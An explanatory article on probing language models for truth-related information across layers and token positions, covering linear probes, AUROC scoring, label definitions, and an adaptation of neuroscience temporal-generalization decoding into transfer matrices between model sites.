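# Where truth-related information appears across the layers and token positions of language models

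## Probes, layers, token positions and what counts as truth

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. As it processes a sentence, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Since 2022, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these activations whether the sentence is true. Truth probes often work well on sentences like the ones in their training data. The model computes a separate set of activations for each token at each stage of processing, or layer, so each probe is trained on activations from a particular token position and layer, and may or may not work at another.

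### One sentence through a transformer

The running example is the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." Marks and Tegmark (2023) used its template in *The Geometry of Truth* to pair large cities with correct and incorrect countries. The model that processes the sentence is a decoder-only transformer, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard design for OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

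The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The city of Paris is in France." becomes eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Many models also add a special marker at the front and split rarer names in two. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. In LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model that recurs in this literature, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

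The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-2-7B. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each layer as two additions. With h(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l, and leaving out a rescaling step:

m(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + Attention[h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1)]

h(i, l) = m(i, l) + FeedForward[m(i, l)]

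Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the current position and the earlier ones. The head then adds the weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the current vector. At "France", a head might put most of its weight on "Paris" and add information about that city. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

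Each step only adds to the vector at a position, so the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer's output stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that the residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers and at different positions. A site is one combination of layer and position. In LLaMA-2-7B, the Paris sentence has 8 × 32 = 256 sites, which together contain about a million numbers.

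The index in the attention formula runs from 1 to i, so no position receives information from the text that follows it. "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Japan." share their first six tokens, so their activations at those six positions are identical in every layer. A probe at "in" therefore cannot distinguish the true sentence from the false one. The model may already give "France" a high probability at that point, but this prediction is the same whichever word comes next. The truth of the sentence can first appear at the country name, and after that at the full stop.

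Information is also delayed across layers, because attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below. If layer 10 computes, at the position of "Paris", which country the city is in, the position of "France" can receive that information from layer 11 onwards. If layer 14 then compares the two countries at "France", the full stop can receive the result from layer 15 onwards. Information moves up through the layers and, within the text, only to later positions. When the model generates text, it appends each new token and repeats the procedure, leaving the vectors at earlier positions unchanged.

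A probe can still beat chance at a position where truth is not available, or not yet computed, if something else in the dataset correlates with truth. For example, if most sentences ending in "China" were true, a probe at the country name would do well just by recognizing the word. Marks and Tegmark guarded against this by sampling countries for the false sentences in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones.

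### Linear probes and how to score them

Most truth probes are linear. The probe takes the activation h at one site, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds everything up together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p(h) = σ(θ · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights θ define a direction in activation space, which for a truth probe is called the truth direction. Moving h along θ raises the score, while moving it at right angles to θ leaves the score unchanged.

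*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the two common methods for finding θ. Logistic regression picks the weights that make the training labels most probable. The difference of class means, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, requires no optimization. It is the average activation of the true sentences minus the average activation of the false ones.

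Logistic regression and difference of means can give different probe directions even at the same layer and token position. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as city size, along another that is not orthogonal to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the city-size direction, because this cancels interference and separates the training examples better. The tilted probe classifies well but does not point along the truth direction. The difference of means does, as long as average city size is the same in both classes. A tilt that suits the interfering features at one layer and position may be wrong at another, so the choice of method can matter when a probe is used somewhere other than where it was trained.

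To score a probe, many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random true item gets a higher score than a random false one. Take three true sentences with raw scores θ · h + b of 2.1, 0.8 and −0.4, and three false ones with 0.5, −0.9 and −1.6. That makes nine pairs, with a 1 wherever the true sentence wins:

| | False: 0.5 | False: −0.9 | False: −1.6 |
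|---|---|---|---|
| True: 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True: 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True: −0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The true sentence scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Flipping the sign of every score would change the AUROC to 1/9, because the probe would still separate the classes but rank them in the wrong order.

Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on where the cut is placed. With the cut at zero, the probe gets four of the six sentences right. Adding 2 to every score puts all six above zero, so the probe labels every sentence true and its accuracy drops to one half, while the AUROC remains 8/9. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) saw a similar effect in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* when they applied a probe to sentences the model had written. One probe had an AUROC of 0.76 but reached only 64% accuracy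 with the usual cut at 0.5. Moving the cut to about 0.88 raised its accuracy to 71%. Activations shift between sites and contexts, so AUROC is the safer measure for comparing sites.

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it might also fit a pattern that the model never learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe trained on sentences about animals scored AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomized model, compared with 1.0 on the real one. For simple statements, at least, the separation between true and false comes from the model's training.

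### Three labels that all go by the name of truth

A probe learns whatever its labels mark, and papers on truth do not all label the same property. Statement truth is whether a sentence given to the model is true, as "Paris is in France" is. Answer correctness is whether the model's own answer correctly answers the question. If a model responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "Lyon is in France", the statement is true but the answer is wrong.

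The third label is whether a response is the one that a task or instruction requires. To illustrate what they do not study, Marks and Tegmark use the prompt "Answer this question incorrectly: what country is Paris in?", followed by "Paris is in Egypt." The statement is false and answers the question incorrectly, but it follows the instruction. A probe that detects fitting replies and a probe that detects false statements would agree here but disagree on nearly all ordinary questions.

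Published datasets mix these kinds of label, even though they describe them in the same terms. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) included film reviews, where the "true" item is a review followed by the right sentiment label. "True" here means the answer that the task calls for. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The answers in the paper's 5,918 labelled question-and-answer pairs came with the benchmark, so the labels describe text the model reads rather than its own output.

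If two labels coincide throughout a probe's training data, its score on similar data cannot show which one it learned. Properties that correlate with truth cause the same problem. Marks and Tegmark built a separate dataset of likely and unlikely text because, in their city sentences, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text.

### How truth probing began

Four studies from 2022 and 2023 set most of the habits of the field, including where to look.

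| Study | Text | Layer | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Questions with each of two possible answers | Last, by default | Last token |
| Azaria and Mitchell | Single statements | Five compared; best 20 (OPT-6.7B) and 16 (LLaMA-2-7B) | Last word |
| Li and colleagues | Question plus answer | All attention heads; best in layer 14 (LLaMA-7B) | Last token |
| Marks and Tegmark | Single statements | 15 (LLaMA-2-13B) | Closing punctuation |

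Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels. They wrote out each question twice, once with each answer, and fitted the probe so that its probabilities for the two versions added up to one and were not both one half. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. They probed the last token at the last layer "for simplicity".

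Their own results gave a reason to look earlier in the network, since middle layers did better than the last ones in two of the models, T5 and UnifiedQA. When they put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, probes on UnifiedQA's encoder (the part that reads the input) kept their accuracy, while probes on the decoder (the part that writes the output) fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. They concluded that intermediate layers depend less on what the model is about to output. However, they saw similar behavior when the added questions were answered correctly, so the unusual format alone may have caused the drop.

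In a paper posted in April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell expected the last layer to mainly handle next-token prediction and the first layers to mainly handle low-level features, so they compared five layers from the middle upwards. They trained a small nonlinear network as a probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy was 71.0% at layer 20 and 64.5% at the last layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, it was 83.0% at the middle layer and 71.1% at the last. On sentences that OPT-6.7B had generated, layer 28 was best, which they could not explain. This was an early sign that the best layer depends on the kind of text as well as on the model.

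Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head rather than on whole layers. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then used the directions they had found to steer the model. They also reported a gap of 40 percentage points between the probes' accuracy and the model's accuracy when writing answers, which they interpreted as knowledge the model fails to express. Some of that gap must come from the comparison, because a probe can get half its cases right by guessing, which the model can't do when it writes answers.

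Marks and Tegmark chose where to probe by copying activations from one run of the model into another to see which ones changed its true-or-false answer. Probing at the closing punctuation also avoided a problem at the last word, where activations sometimes grouped by the word itself, with all the sentences ending in "China" together whether true or false.

All four ended up at or next to the end of the text because of causal attention. Only the last position has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out in a different context. Bao and colleagues give the same reason for their choice, and Liu and colleagues describe the last token as a common stand-in for the whole sentence. Information about truth can therefore reach the last token, but experiments have to show whether the model gathers it there, and later studies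 have criticized using the last token by default.

### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe shows that a classifier can recover truth from the activations at a site, but not that the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that activations may hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that nothing downstream reads. The residual stream makes this quite likely, since what one layer writes persists by default. If the model compares Paris with France in layer 14 and uses the result in layer 16, a probe may still find that result in layer 25.

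One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to remove that information and see how the output changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this for properties other than truth. They found a direction with a probe, deleted it from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance dropped. For truth, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. The features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that affected the model's behavior. Switching off features chosen for both their closeness and how strongly they were active changed the behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times the rate for features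 chosen by closeness alone.

A probe's failure is also ambiguous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can miss information that is present but that no single direction captures. A model could therefore use information about truth at a layer and token position where every linear probe scores at chance.

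## How neuroscientists decode brain activity over time

A probe that works at one layer and token position doesn't show whether the same information has the same form elsewhere. Neuroscientists had earlier faced a similar question about brain activity at different times. They record this activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the faint magnetic fields around the head. Both methods record from many sensors every few milliseconds. Training a classifier on the readings from one moment can show whether they contain a piece of information, and testing that classifier at other moments can show whether the information keeps its form. This second test, called temporal generalization, is the basis for transfer tests inside language models.

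### One classifier per time point

*An introduction to time-resolved decoding analysis for M/EEG* (Carlson, Grootswagers and Robinson, 2019) explains the basic method with an imaginary experiment. A participant sees an X 40 times and an O 40 times while 64 EEG sensors record brain activity. Each of the 80 trials is represented as a point in 64-dimensional space, using the sensor readings from 100 milliseconds after the image appears. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates X trials from O trials. A linear truth probe is the same kind of classifier, but its inputs are the entries of an activation vector instead of sensor readings.

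The experimenter splits the trials into four blocks, trains a classifier on three and tests it on the fourth, and rotates until every block has been the test set. The average accuracy is the score for that time point. Repeating this with a new classifier at every time point gives a curve of accuracy over time, which shows when the letter can be read from the brain signal.

*The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* (Hebart, Bankson and colleagues, 2018) computed such curves for 17 people in an MEG scanner. A cue told participants which of four judgements to make, such as one about color or size, about a picture that appeared two seconds later. Information about the pictured object peaked 104 ms after the picture appeared. Information about the task peaked 100 ms after the cue, faded, and then rose again from 242 ms after the picture appeared. The curve can't show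 whether the second rise was the same activity returning or new activity.

The classifier's weights also don't reliably show where the information is. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus electrical noise from the room, and a second sensor picks up only the noise. The classifier does better if it subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a large weight even though it has no information about the letter. Logistic regression tilts a truth direction away from an unrelated feature for the same reason.

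### Testing every classifier at every other time

King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, proposed taking the classifier trained at each time point and testing it at every time point without retraining it. The scores form a square matrix, with one row per training time and one column per test time. The diagonal, where the two times match, is the ordinary decoding curve. Each row shows when the activity pattern learned by that row's classifier is present.

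A simple model shows what the scores depend on. Let the sensor readings on one trial be

x(t) = y · d(t) + noise

where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, d(t) is the pattern that separates the classes at time t, and the noise is independent and equally strong in every sensor, with standard deviation s. An ideal classifier has weights equal to d(t). If it moves to another time t′, its AUC (the neuroscientists' usual name for AUROC) is

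AUC(t, t′) = Φ(√2 · |d(t′)| · cos θ / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, |d(t′)| is the signal strength at the test time, and θ is the angle between the two patterns. If the patterns point the same way, the classifier does as well as one trained at t′. It scores 0.5 if they are at right angles and below 0.5 if they point in opposite directions.

King and Dehaene simulated seven kinds of brain activity to see what their matrices look like.

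| Pattern | Simulated activity | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Three regions respond at three separate times | Three separate patches on the diagonal |
| Sustained | One region stays active | A filled square |
| Chain | Many regions respond one after another | A narrow band along the diagonal |
| Reactivated | A region falls silent and responds again later | Extra patches away from the diagonal |
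| Oscillating | A region's activity reverses its sign | Patches below chance |
| Ramping | A region's activity grows slowly | A slightly asymmetric square |
| Jittered | Activity starts at a different time on each trial | A matrix blurred in both directions |

Sustained, chain and reactivated activity all give the same decoding curve. Take three time points and three sensors, and set the noise so that a classifier scores 0.8 at its own training time. In the sustained case, sensor 1 separates the classes at all three times. In the chain, sensor 1 does so first, then sensor 2, then sensor 3. In the reactivated case, the order is sensor 1, sensor 2, sensor 1. The formula then gives these scores at test times 1, 2 and 3:

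| Training time | Sustained | Chain | Reactivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 |

All three diagonals are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, so someone who plotted only the curve could not tell the codes apart. The code is stable in the sustained case and changes over time in the chain. In the reactivated case, if sensor 1 came back with the opposite sign, the two off-diagonal corner cells would be 0.2.

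Real matrices often mix these patterns. In the experiment by Hebart and colleagues, task classifiers mostly worked within one period, either before or after the picture appeared, which gave two blocks on the diagonal. But classifiers from the last half second before the picture also worked for more than a second after it appeared, while those from early in the cue period stopped working about 200 ms after it appeared. The task information during the picture was therefore partly new and partly a continuation of what participants had just been holding in mind. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* describes a case closer to reactivation. Object information peaked at about 120 and 200 ms. Classifiers did not transfer between the two peaks, but those from the first peak transferred to some extent to a period between 350 and 500 ms.

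### Held-out trials and ranking scores

Cross-validation is needed even when a classifier is trained at one time point and tested at another. Noise in MEG recordings is autocorrelated, so a random fluctuation partly persists from one moment to the next. If a classifier fits the noise in its training trials at 200 ms, it can classify the same trials correctly at 210 ms even when neither moment contains any information about the stimulus. The result would look like a short-lived code. Experimenters avoid this by testing on trials that the classifier was not trained on at any time point.

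King and Dehaene prefer AUC to accuracy because an overall shift in activity between two times can ruin a classifier's accuracy without changing how it ranks the trials, as can also happen with truth probes.

### A chain and a sustained state in response to sounds

The clearest early demonstration is *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* (King, Gramfort and colleagues, 2014). Nine volunteers listened to sequences of five sounds in an MEG scanner. In some sequences all five sounds were the same, and in others the last one differed, which was a local surprise. Within each block, one type of sequence made up 80% of trials, so the other type was a global surprise. In a block where most sequences ended with a different sound, five identical sounds were globally but not locally surprising.

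The team expected a local surprise to produce a chain of activity, because in predictive-coding theories an unexpected sound triggers an error signal that travels from one brain area to the next. They expected a single pattern of activity to persist when a whole sequence broke the rule, since registering that should involve working memory.

The matrices largely matched the predictions. Local surprise was readable from about 100 to 450 ms after the fifth sound, with a peak AUC of 0.70, but each classifier worked for only about 100 ms on average, so the matrix showed a diagonal band. Global surprise was readable from about 150 ms until the recording ended at 700 ms, and most classifiers worked across nearly all of that window, which gave a square. Before 350 ms, transferred classifiers did slightly worse than classifiers trained at the time being tested, so the code changed a little before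 it stabilized. The AUC for global surprise was 0.66 at 350 ms, close to the peak for local surprise, so a difference in signal strength is unlikely to explain the two shapes.

One part of the local matrix did not fit a chain. A classifier trained at 114 ms scored 0.71 at that time but 0.34 at 200 ms, where it systematically misclassified standard sounds as deviant. King and colleagues concluded that the pattern had partly reversed and partly been replaced. The decoding curve never dropped to chance in the middle, as it would have if the pattern had simply flipped its sign and passed through zero. The reversed scores were also further from perfect than the scores on the diagonal.

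They offered two explanations for the reversal. The brain areas that were first active may later have been inhibited, or currents may have flowed out of the cortex and then back in. Their data could not distinguish between the two. King and Dehaene describe a similar reversal in an experiment by Thomas Carlson and colleagues, where classifiers trained to decode an image's position at the time it appeared scored below chance when it disappeared. King and Dehaene listed the cause of such reversals among the field's open questions.

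### Changing codes in speech and typing

Ordinary speech is harder than five isolated sounds, because the next word arrives while the brain is still processing the last one. For *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025) recorded MEG from 21 native English speakers who listened to two hours of stories. They labelled the words with 54 linguistic features in six levels, from speech sounds to meaning. They removed the part of the MEG signal that the loudness and pitch of the speech could predict. Then they fitted linear models at each time around the end of a word and tested each one at all the other times.

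Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) did a similar analysis of language production in *From Thought to Action*. They recorded 35 skilled typists, some with MEG and some with EEG, as the typists typed sentences they had briefly memorized. For each kind of information, the table shows how long it could be decoded and how long a single classifier kept working. The second figure is an average over classifiers for speech, but for typing it describes only the classifier trained at the onset of the item.

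| Study | Kind of information | Readable for | One classifier works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwilliams and colleagues | Speech sounds | 184 ms | 64 ms |
| | Word form | 752 ms | 384 ms |
| | Word class and related features | 536 ms | 224 ms |
| | Steps in building sentence structure | 1,392 ms | 720 ms |
| Zhang and colleagues | Letters | 1.1 s | 280 ms |
| | Syllables | 1.4 s | 320 ms |
| | Words | 2.8 s | 360 ms |
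| | Context | 3 s | 780 ms |

In every row, the information lasts longer than a single classifier can read it, because the code changes. The code also tends to change more slowly at higher levels of language, although word class in the speech study is an exception.

Gwilliams and colleagues argue that the brain moves information around like this to keep successive items apart. They simulated responses to a feature that switched between +1 and −1 with each word. When the feature had a fixed pattern of activity, responses to neighboring words overlapped and cancelled each other at the real pace of the stories, and a classifier could not recover the feature. The classifier could recover it when they put two seconds of silence between the words, and also at normal speed when the response moved across three different patterns. Responses overlap heavily in the typing data too, where a key press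 lasted about 103 ms but Zhang and colleagues could decode up to five successive letters from a single moment of MEG.

The simulation shows that a changing code would solve the interference problem, but not that the brain uses one for this purpose. Gwilliams and colleagues also suggest that the changing code resembles position encodings, which represent each token's position in a transformer's input, but they did not test this.

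A label that stays nearly constant over time can make a code look stable when it is not, so the team interprets its fifth level, syntactic state, with caution. At this level, a single classifier worked for 1,600 ms on average, longer than the 1,250 ms for which the team reported the information as readable. Syntactic state features change little from one word to the next, so a classifier that reads the current word's value will often be right about the next word too. When the team simulated a brief brain response to the same features, they also seemed to last much longer than the response.

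### Two kinds of code in one brain area

The ventral anterior temporal lobe, on the underside of the brain, helps people recognize what things are. In *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation*, Frisby, Halai and colleagues (2026) studied this region in 18 patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for monitoring before surgery. The patients named 100 line drawings, half of animals and half of objects such as tools and buildings. The team trained logistic regression classifiers on the recordings at 10 ms intervals to tell animals from objects, holding out ten drawings at a time for testing.

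The classifiers used either the raw voltage or the signal's power at frequencies from 4 to 200 Hz. With both inputs, accuracy rose to about 0.7 by 200 ms and stayed above chance throughout the 1,650 ms that the team analyzed. A classifier trained at one time worked only at nearby times. This window was narrow at first and widened later, so the code changed quickly and then more slowly. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy*, an earlier study of the same brain area, found a related progression in an artificial neural network, where early classifiers failed quickly and later ones worked over a wider window.

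The matrix for high-frequency power (60 to 200 Hz) was different. Classifiers trained on late activity worked well at all earlier times, back to when animals could first be distinguished from objects, but classifiers trained on early activity gradually failed at later times. Frisby and colleagues suggest that the electrodes all respond to animals from the start, but their responses fade at different speeds. The classifiers use a penalty that favors using few electrodes, so an early classifier selects those with the strongest responses, which are also the first to fade. A late classifier selects electrodes that respond for longer, and these were already informative early on.

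The same brain area, in the same task, can appear to have a changing code or a mostly stable one depending on which part of the signal the classifier gets. The team scored its classifiers by accuracy, so an overall shift in voltage could explain some of the failed transfer, but it can't easily explain the changes in the classifiers' weights. At 600 ms, higher voltage at the very front of the area counted as evidence for an object, but at 800 ms it counted as evidence for an animal.

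### Strong signals, weak signals and uncertain timing

A matrix can also change shape because the signal gets stronger or weaker. In the ramping simulation, King and Dehaene got higher scores when they trained on a strong signal and tested on a weak one than when they did the reverse, because a classifier trained on a weak signal estimates the pattern poorly. But the formula above implies an opposite effect, since a good classifier's score grows with the strength of the signal at the test time. A classifier trained in a weak period may therefore score higher in a strong period than in the weak period itself. Asymmetry between two times is not enough to show that the code has changed, and its direction can depend on the classifier and the amount of data. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* averages the two directions, which removes the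 asymmetry and any information it carries.

Frisby and colleagues use a safer test that compares four cells. They look for pairs of times where each classifier does well at the time it was trained on and clearly worse at the other. In the simple model, a change in signal strength alone cannot produce this result, because neither transfer score can fall below the lower of the two diagonal scores. Real signals have several components, though, and a classifier may pick up different ones at different noise levels. To examine this risk, *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction* simulated 200 artificial voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) with separate noise levels for training and testing.

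Variable timing has the opposite effect and makes a changing code look stable. If a step in a chain happens at 180 ms on some trials and 240 ms on others, a classifier trained at 200 ms is fitted to a mixture of steps, so it transfers across a longer period than any single step lasts. The width of a diagonal band is therefore an upper estimate of how long each pattern lasts, unless the experimenter can line up the trials more precisely.

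### Comparing the classifiers themselves

Some codes are indistinguishable even in a clean matrix. Suppose the separating pattern is (1, 0) at one time and (1, 1) at a later time, because a second sensor has joined in. A classifier trained at the earlier time uses only the first sensor, so it scores the same at both times. Its row looks stable, although the pattern has turned by 45 degrees. Retraining at the later time would give a better score, but in noisy data the gain may be too small to detect.

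*Temporal evolution of Neural Codes* uses simulations to show that different processes, such as growing activity in the same units and recruitment of new ones, can give matching matrices. It proposes two additional measures based on the classifiers' weights. The first is the angle between the weights from two times,

cos θ = w(t) · w(t′) / (|w(t)| · |w(t′)|)

and the second is how evenly the weights are spread over the sensors or units. In the example with two sensors, the angle would reveal the change that the first row misses. But weights also adapt to noise, as in the example of the sensor that picks up only the room. If the noise changes between two times, the weights can turn while the pattern that separates the classes stays put. The angle is most useful together with transfer scores.

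### Cluster tests and the start of an effect

A decoding curve has hundreds of points and a matrix has tens of thousands of cells, so some will exceed chance by luck. Neuroscientists usually correct for this with a cluster-based permutation test. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* describes one version for curves. The researchers subtract the chance level from each participant's curve, mark the time points that pass a preliminary threshold across the group, and measure the length of each unbroken run. They then repeat the measurement 1,000 times, each time flipping the sign of the whole curve for randomly chosen participants. If an observed run lasts 40 time points and 12 of the 1,000 sign-flipped datasets contain a run at least that long, the p-value is about 0.012.

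The same idea works on a matrix. *Sensory modality- and load-dependent changes across cortical working memory representations* looks for connected patches of cells and adds up the test statistics within each patch. Tests based on cluster size detect weak, long-lasting effects well but can miss strong, brief ones.

The test's null hypothesis is that there is no effect anywhere, so a significant result supports the claim that there is an effect somewhere, but does not establish where a cluster begins. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* advises against reporting that an effect was significant between two particular time points, since the test does not examine the edges of the cluster. *SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)*, citing Sassenhagen and Draschkow, attributes this limit to the procedure's lack of control over the rate of false alarms at individual times. Likewise,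 a large significant patch around the diagonal of a matrix can include distant cells where the classifier does not transfer.

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in when an effect starts by resampling the participants many times, finding the start in each new sample, and reporting the range. Hebart and colleagues found that task information rose 242 ms after the picture appeared, with a 95% interval of 167 to 308 ms. Researchers who claim that one kind of information appears 20 or 30 ms before another need to compare the two starting times directly, rather than rely on two clusters that begin at different times.

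## Adapting the method to a language model

The temporal generalization test can be applied inside a language model by replacing moments with sites and trials with sentences. Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) did this in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, using layers instead of time points to study word order in Greek.

### The transfer matrix

Write (l, t) for the site at layer l and token position t. The procedure has four steps:

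1. Collect true and false sentences of one kind, such as the city sentences, and record the activation h(l, t) at every site.
2. Set some of the sentences aside for testing.
3. At each site, train a linear probe w(l, t) on the remaining sentences.
4. Score every probe, unchanged, on the test sentences at every site (l′, t′), and record the AUROC:

M[(l, t), (l′, t′)] = AUROC of the scores w(l, t) · h(l′, t′)

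The result is a transfer matrix, with training sites as rows and test sites as columns. The diagonal shows same-site decoding. The Paris sentence has 256 sites in a 32-layer model, so its matrix has 65,536 cells. Most of these cells serve only as a check. If each city appears in one true and one false sentence, the two versions have identical activations up to the country name, and any probe must score exactly 0.5 on them. Any other score means there is an error in the data or the split. The country name and the full stop account for the remaining 64 sites, which give 4,096 cells.

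Keeping the position fixed at the full stop and varying the layer reduces the matrix to a 32 × 32 table, which shows whether a truth direction lasts as the layers add to the vector. Keeping the layer fixed and varying the position shows whether different tokens represent truth in the same way. The second comparison is most useful in longer texts, where a probe trained at the end of a statement can be tested on the words that follow it.

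Following information from one token to another requires varying both the layer and the token position, because each such move takes at least one layer. Suppose layer 14 computes the truth of the sentence at "France", and attention in layer 15 copies it to the full stop. Comparing the two positions at layer 14 would show no transfer, because the full stop has no truth signal at that layer. A probe trained on "France" at layer 14 and tested on the full stop at layer 15 could detect the copy. It may still fail, because an attention head multiplies its input by learned matrices before adding the result to the new position, and this can change the direction of the truth signal.

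The architecture also limits how two sites can come to share a signal, because information never moves to lower layers or earlier positions. If a probe trained on the country name at layer 20 also works on the full stop at layer 10, the signal at the full stop was not copied from the country name at layer 20. Both sites may have received it from a common source in a lower layer, or the model may have computed it twice in the same form.

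### How layers and positions differ from time

Layers run in a fixed order, but depth in a network is not much like time in a brain. Brain activity tends to fade unless something sustains it, so a classifier that works for a whole second is evidence of a sustaining process. The residual stream keeps a signal unless a later layer cancels it. If layer 14 writes a truth signal at the full stop and none does, a probe trained at layer 14 will keep working up to layer 32, apart from interference added by later layers. A square block of high scores across layers is therefore expected, and it doesn't show that the later layers use the signal. A change in the signal's direction is more informative, since some layer must have added something to cause it.

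Token positions also differ from moments in time, because the activations at earlier positions stay fixed and attention can read them again. If truth is decodable at the end of a statement but not ten tokens later, the model may not have copied the information forward, but attention can still retrieve it from the earlier position.

*Represented but misread* (2026) shows how probe results can differ between token positions. The study trained probes on base models and applied them to the same models after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Where the test was informative, results on the tokens of the text itself were essentially unchanged. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the transferred probes did worse, and the gap grew with depth. Probes trained on the post-trained models could still recover the information at that position,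 although in four of the six model families they did less well on at least one set of texts. A researcher who tested only the last position might have concluded that post-training had damaged the model's representation of the text.

Positions also need to be matched by their role in the sentence rather than by number. If each word is one token, the seventh token of "The city of Paris is in France." is the country name, but the seventh token of "The city of Ho Chi Minh City is in Vietnam." is "City", where the model has not yet seen the country. A matrix indexed by token number would mix these two roles, much as variable timing blurs a matrix of brain activity. Zacharopoulos and colleagues aligned their Greek sentences on the word that opens the relative clause, and averaged the vectors of words that the model splits into several tokens. *Represented but misread* grouped positions into the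 instruction, the text, the question after it and the final token.

Noise also means something different for a language model. MEG recordings differ between repetitions of the same stimulus, but a language model computes the same activations each time it processes the same sentence, apart from tiny rounding differences. For a truth probe, noise is the variation in activations that comes from sentence properties other than truth, such as the city, its country or how common the words are. The model processes these properties too, so the distribution of the noise can differ between sites.

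### What a transfer score reveals about direction

A simple case shows how the AUROC depends on the angle between two directions. Let δ be the average activation of the true sentences at the test site minus that of the false ones. Suppose the activations within each class are Gaussian with the same standard deviation s in every direction. The separation between the classes is then d′ = |δ| / s.

Now take a probe of length 1 from another site, at an angle θ to δ. Its average scores for true and false sentences differ by |δ| cos θ, and the scores within each class have standard deviation s. If we draw one true and one false sentence at random, the difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean |δ| cos θ and standard deviation √2 · s. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

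AUROC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2)

This is the formula for brain recordings, with d′ in place of 2|d|/s. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove a version for noise of any shape, which replaces d′ cos θ with w · δ / √(wᵀΣw). Σ is the average covariance within the two classes, a table of how strongly each pair of activation entries varies together. The proof only requires the probe's scores to be Gaussian within each class.

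| Angle θ | d′ = 1 | d′ = 3 | d′ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 120° | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 180° | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With d′ = 6, a probe that points 60° away from the best direction still scores 0.98, so high transfer shows that two sites use related directions but does not prove that they use the same one. Two random directions would rarely transfer this well, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions they are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves the corresponding result for two contexts. A probe moved from one context to the other works to the extent that the class differences in both point the same way, and it ranks the classes wrongly if they point in opposing directions.

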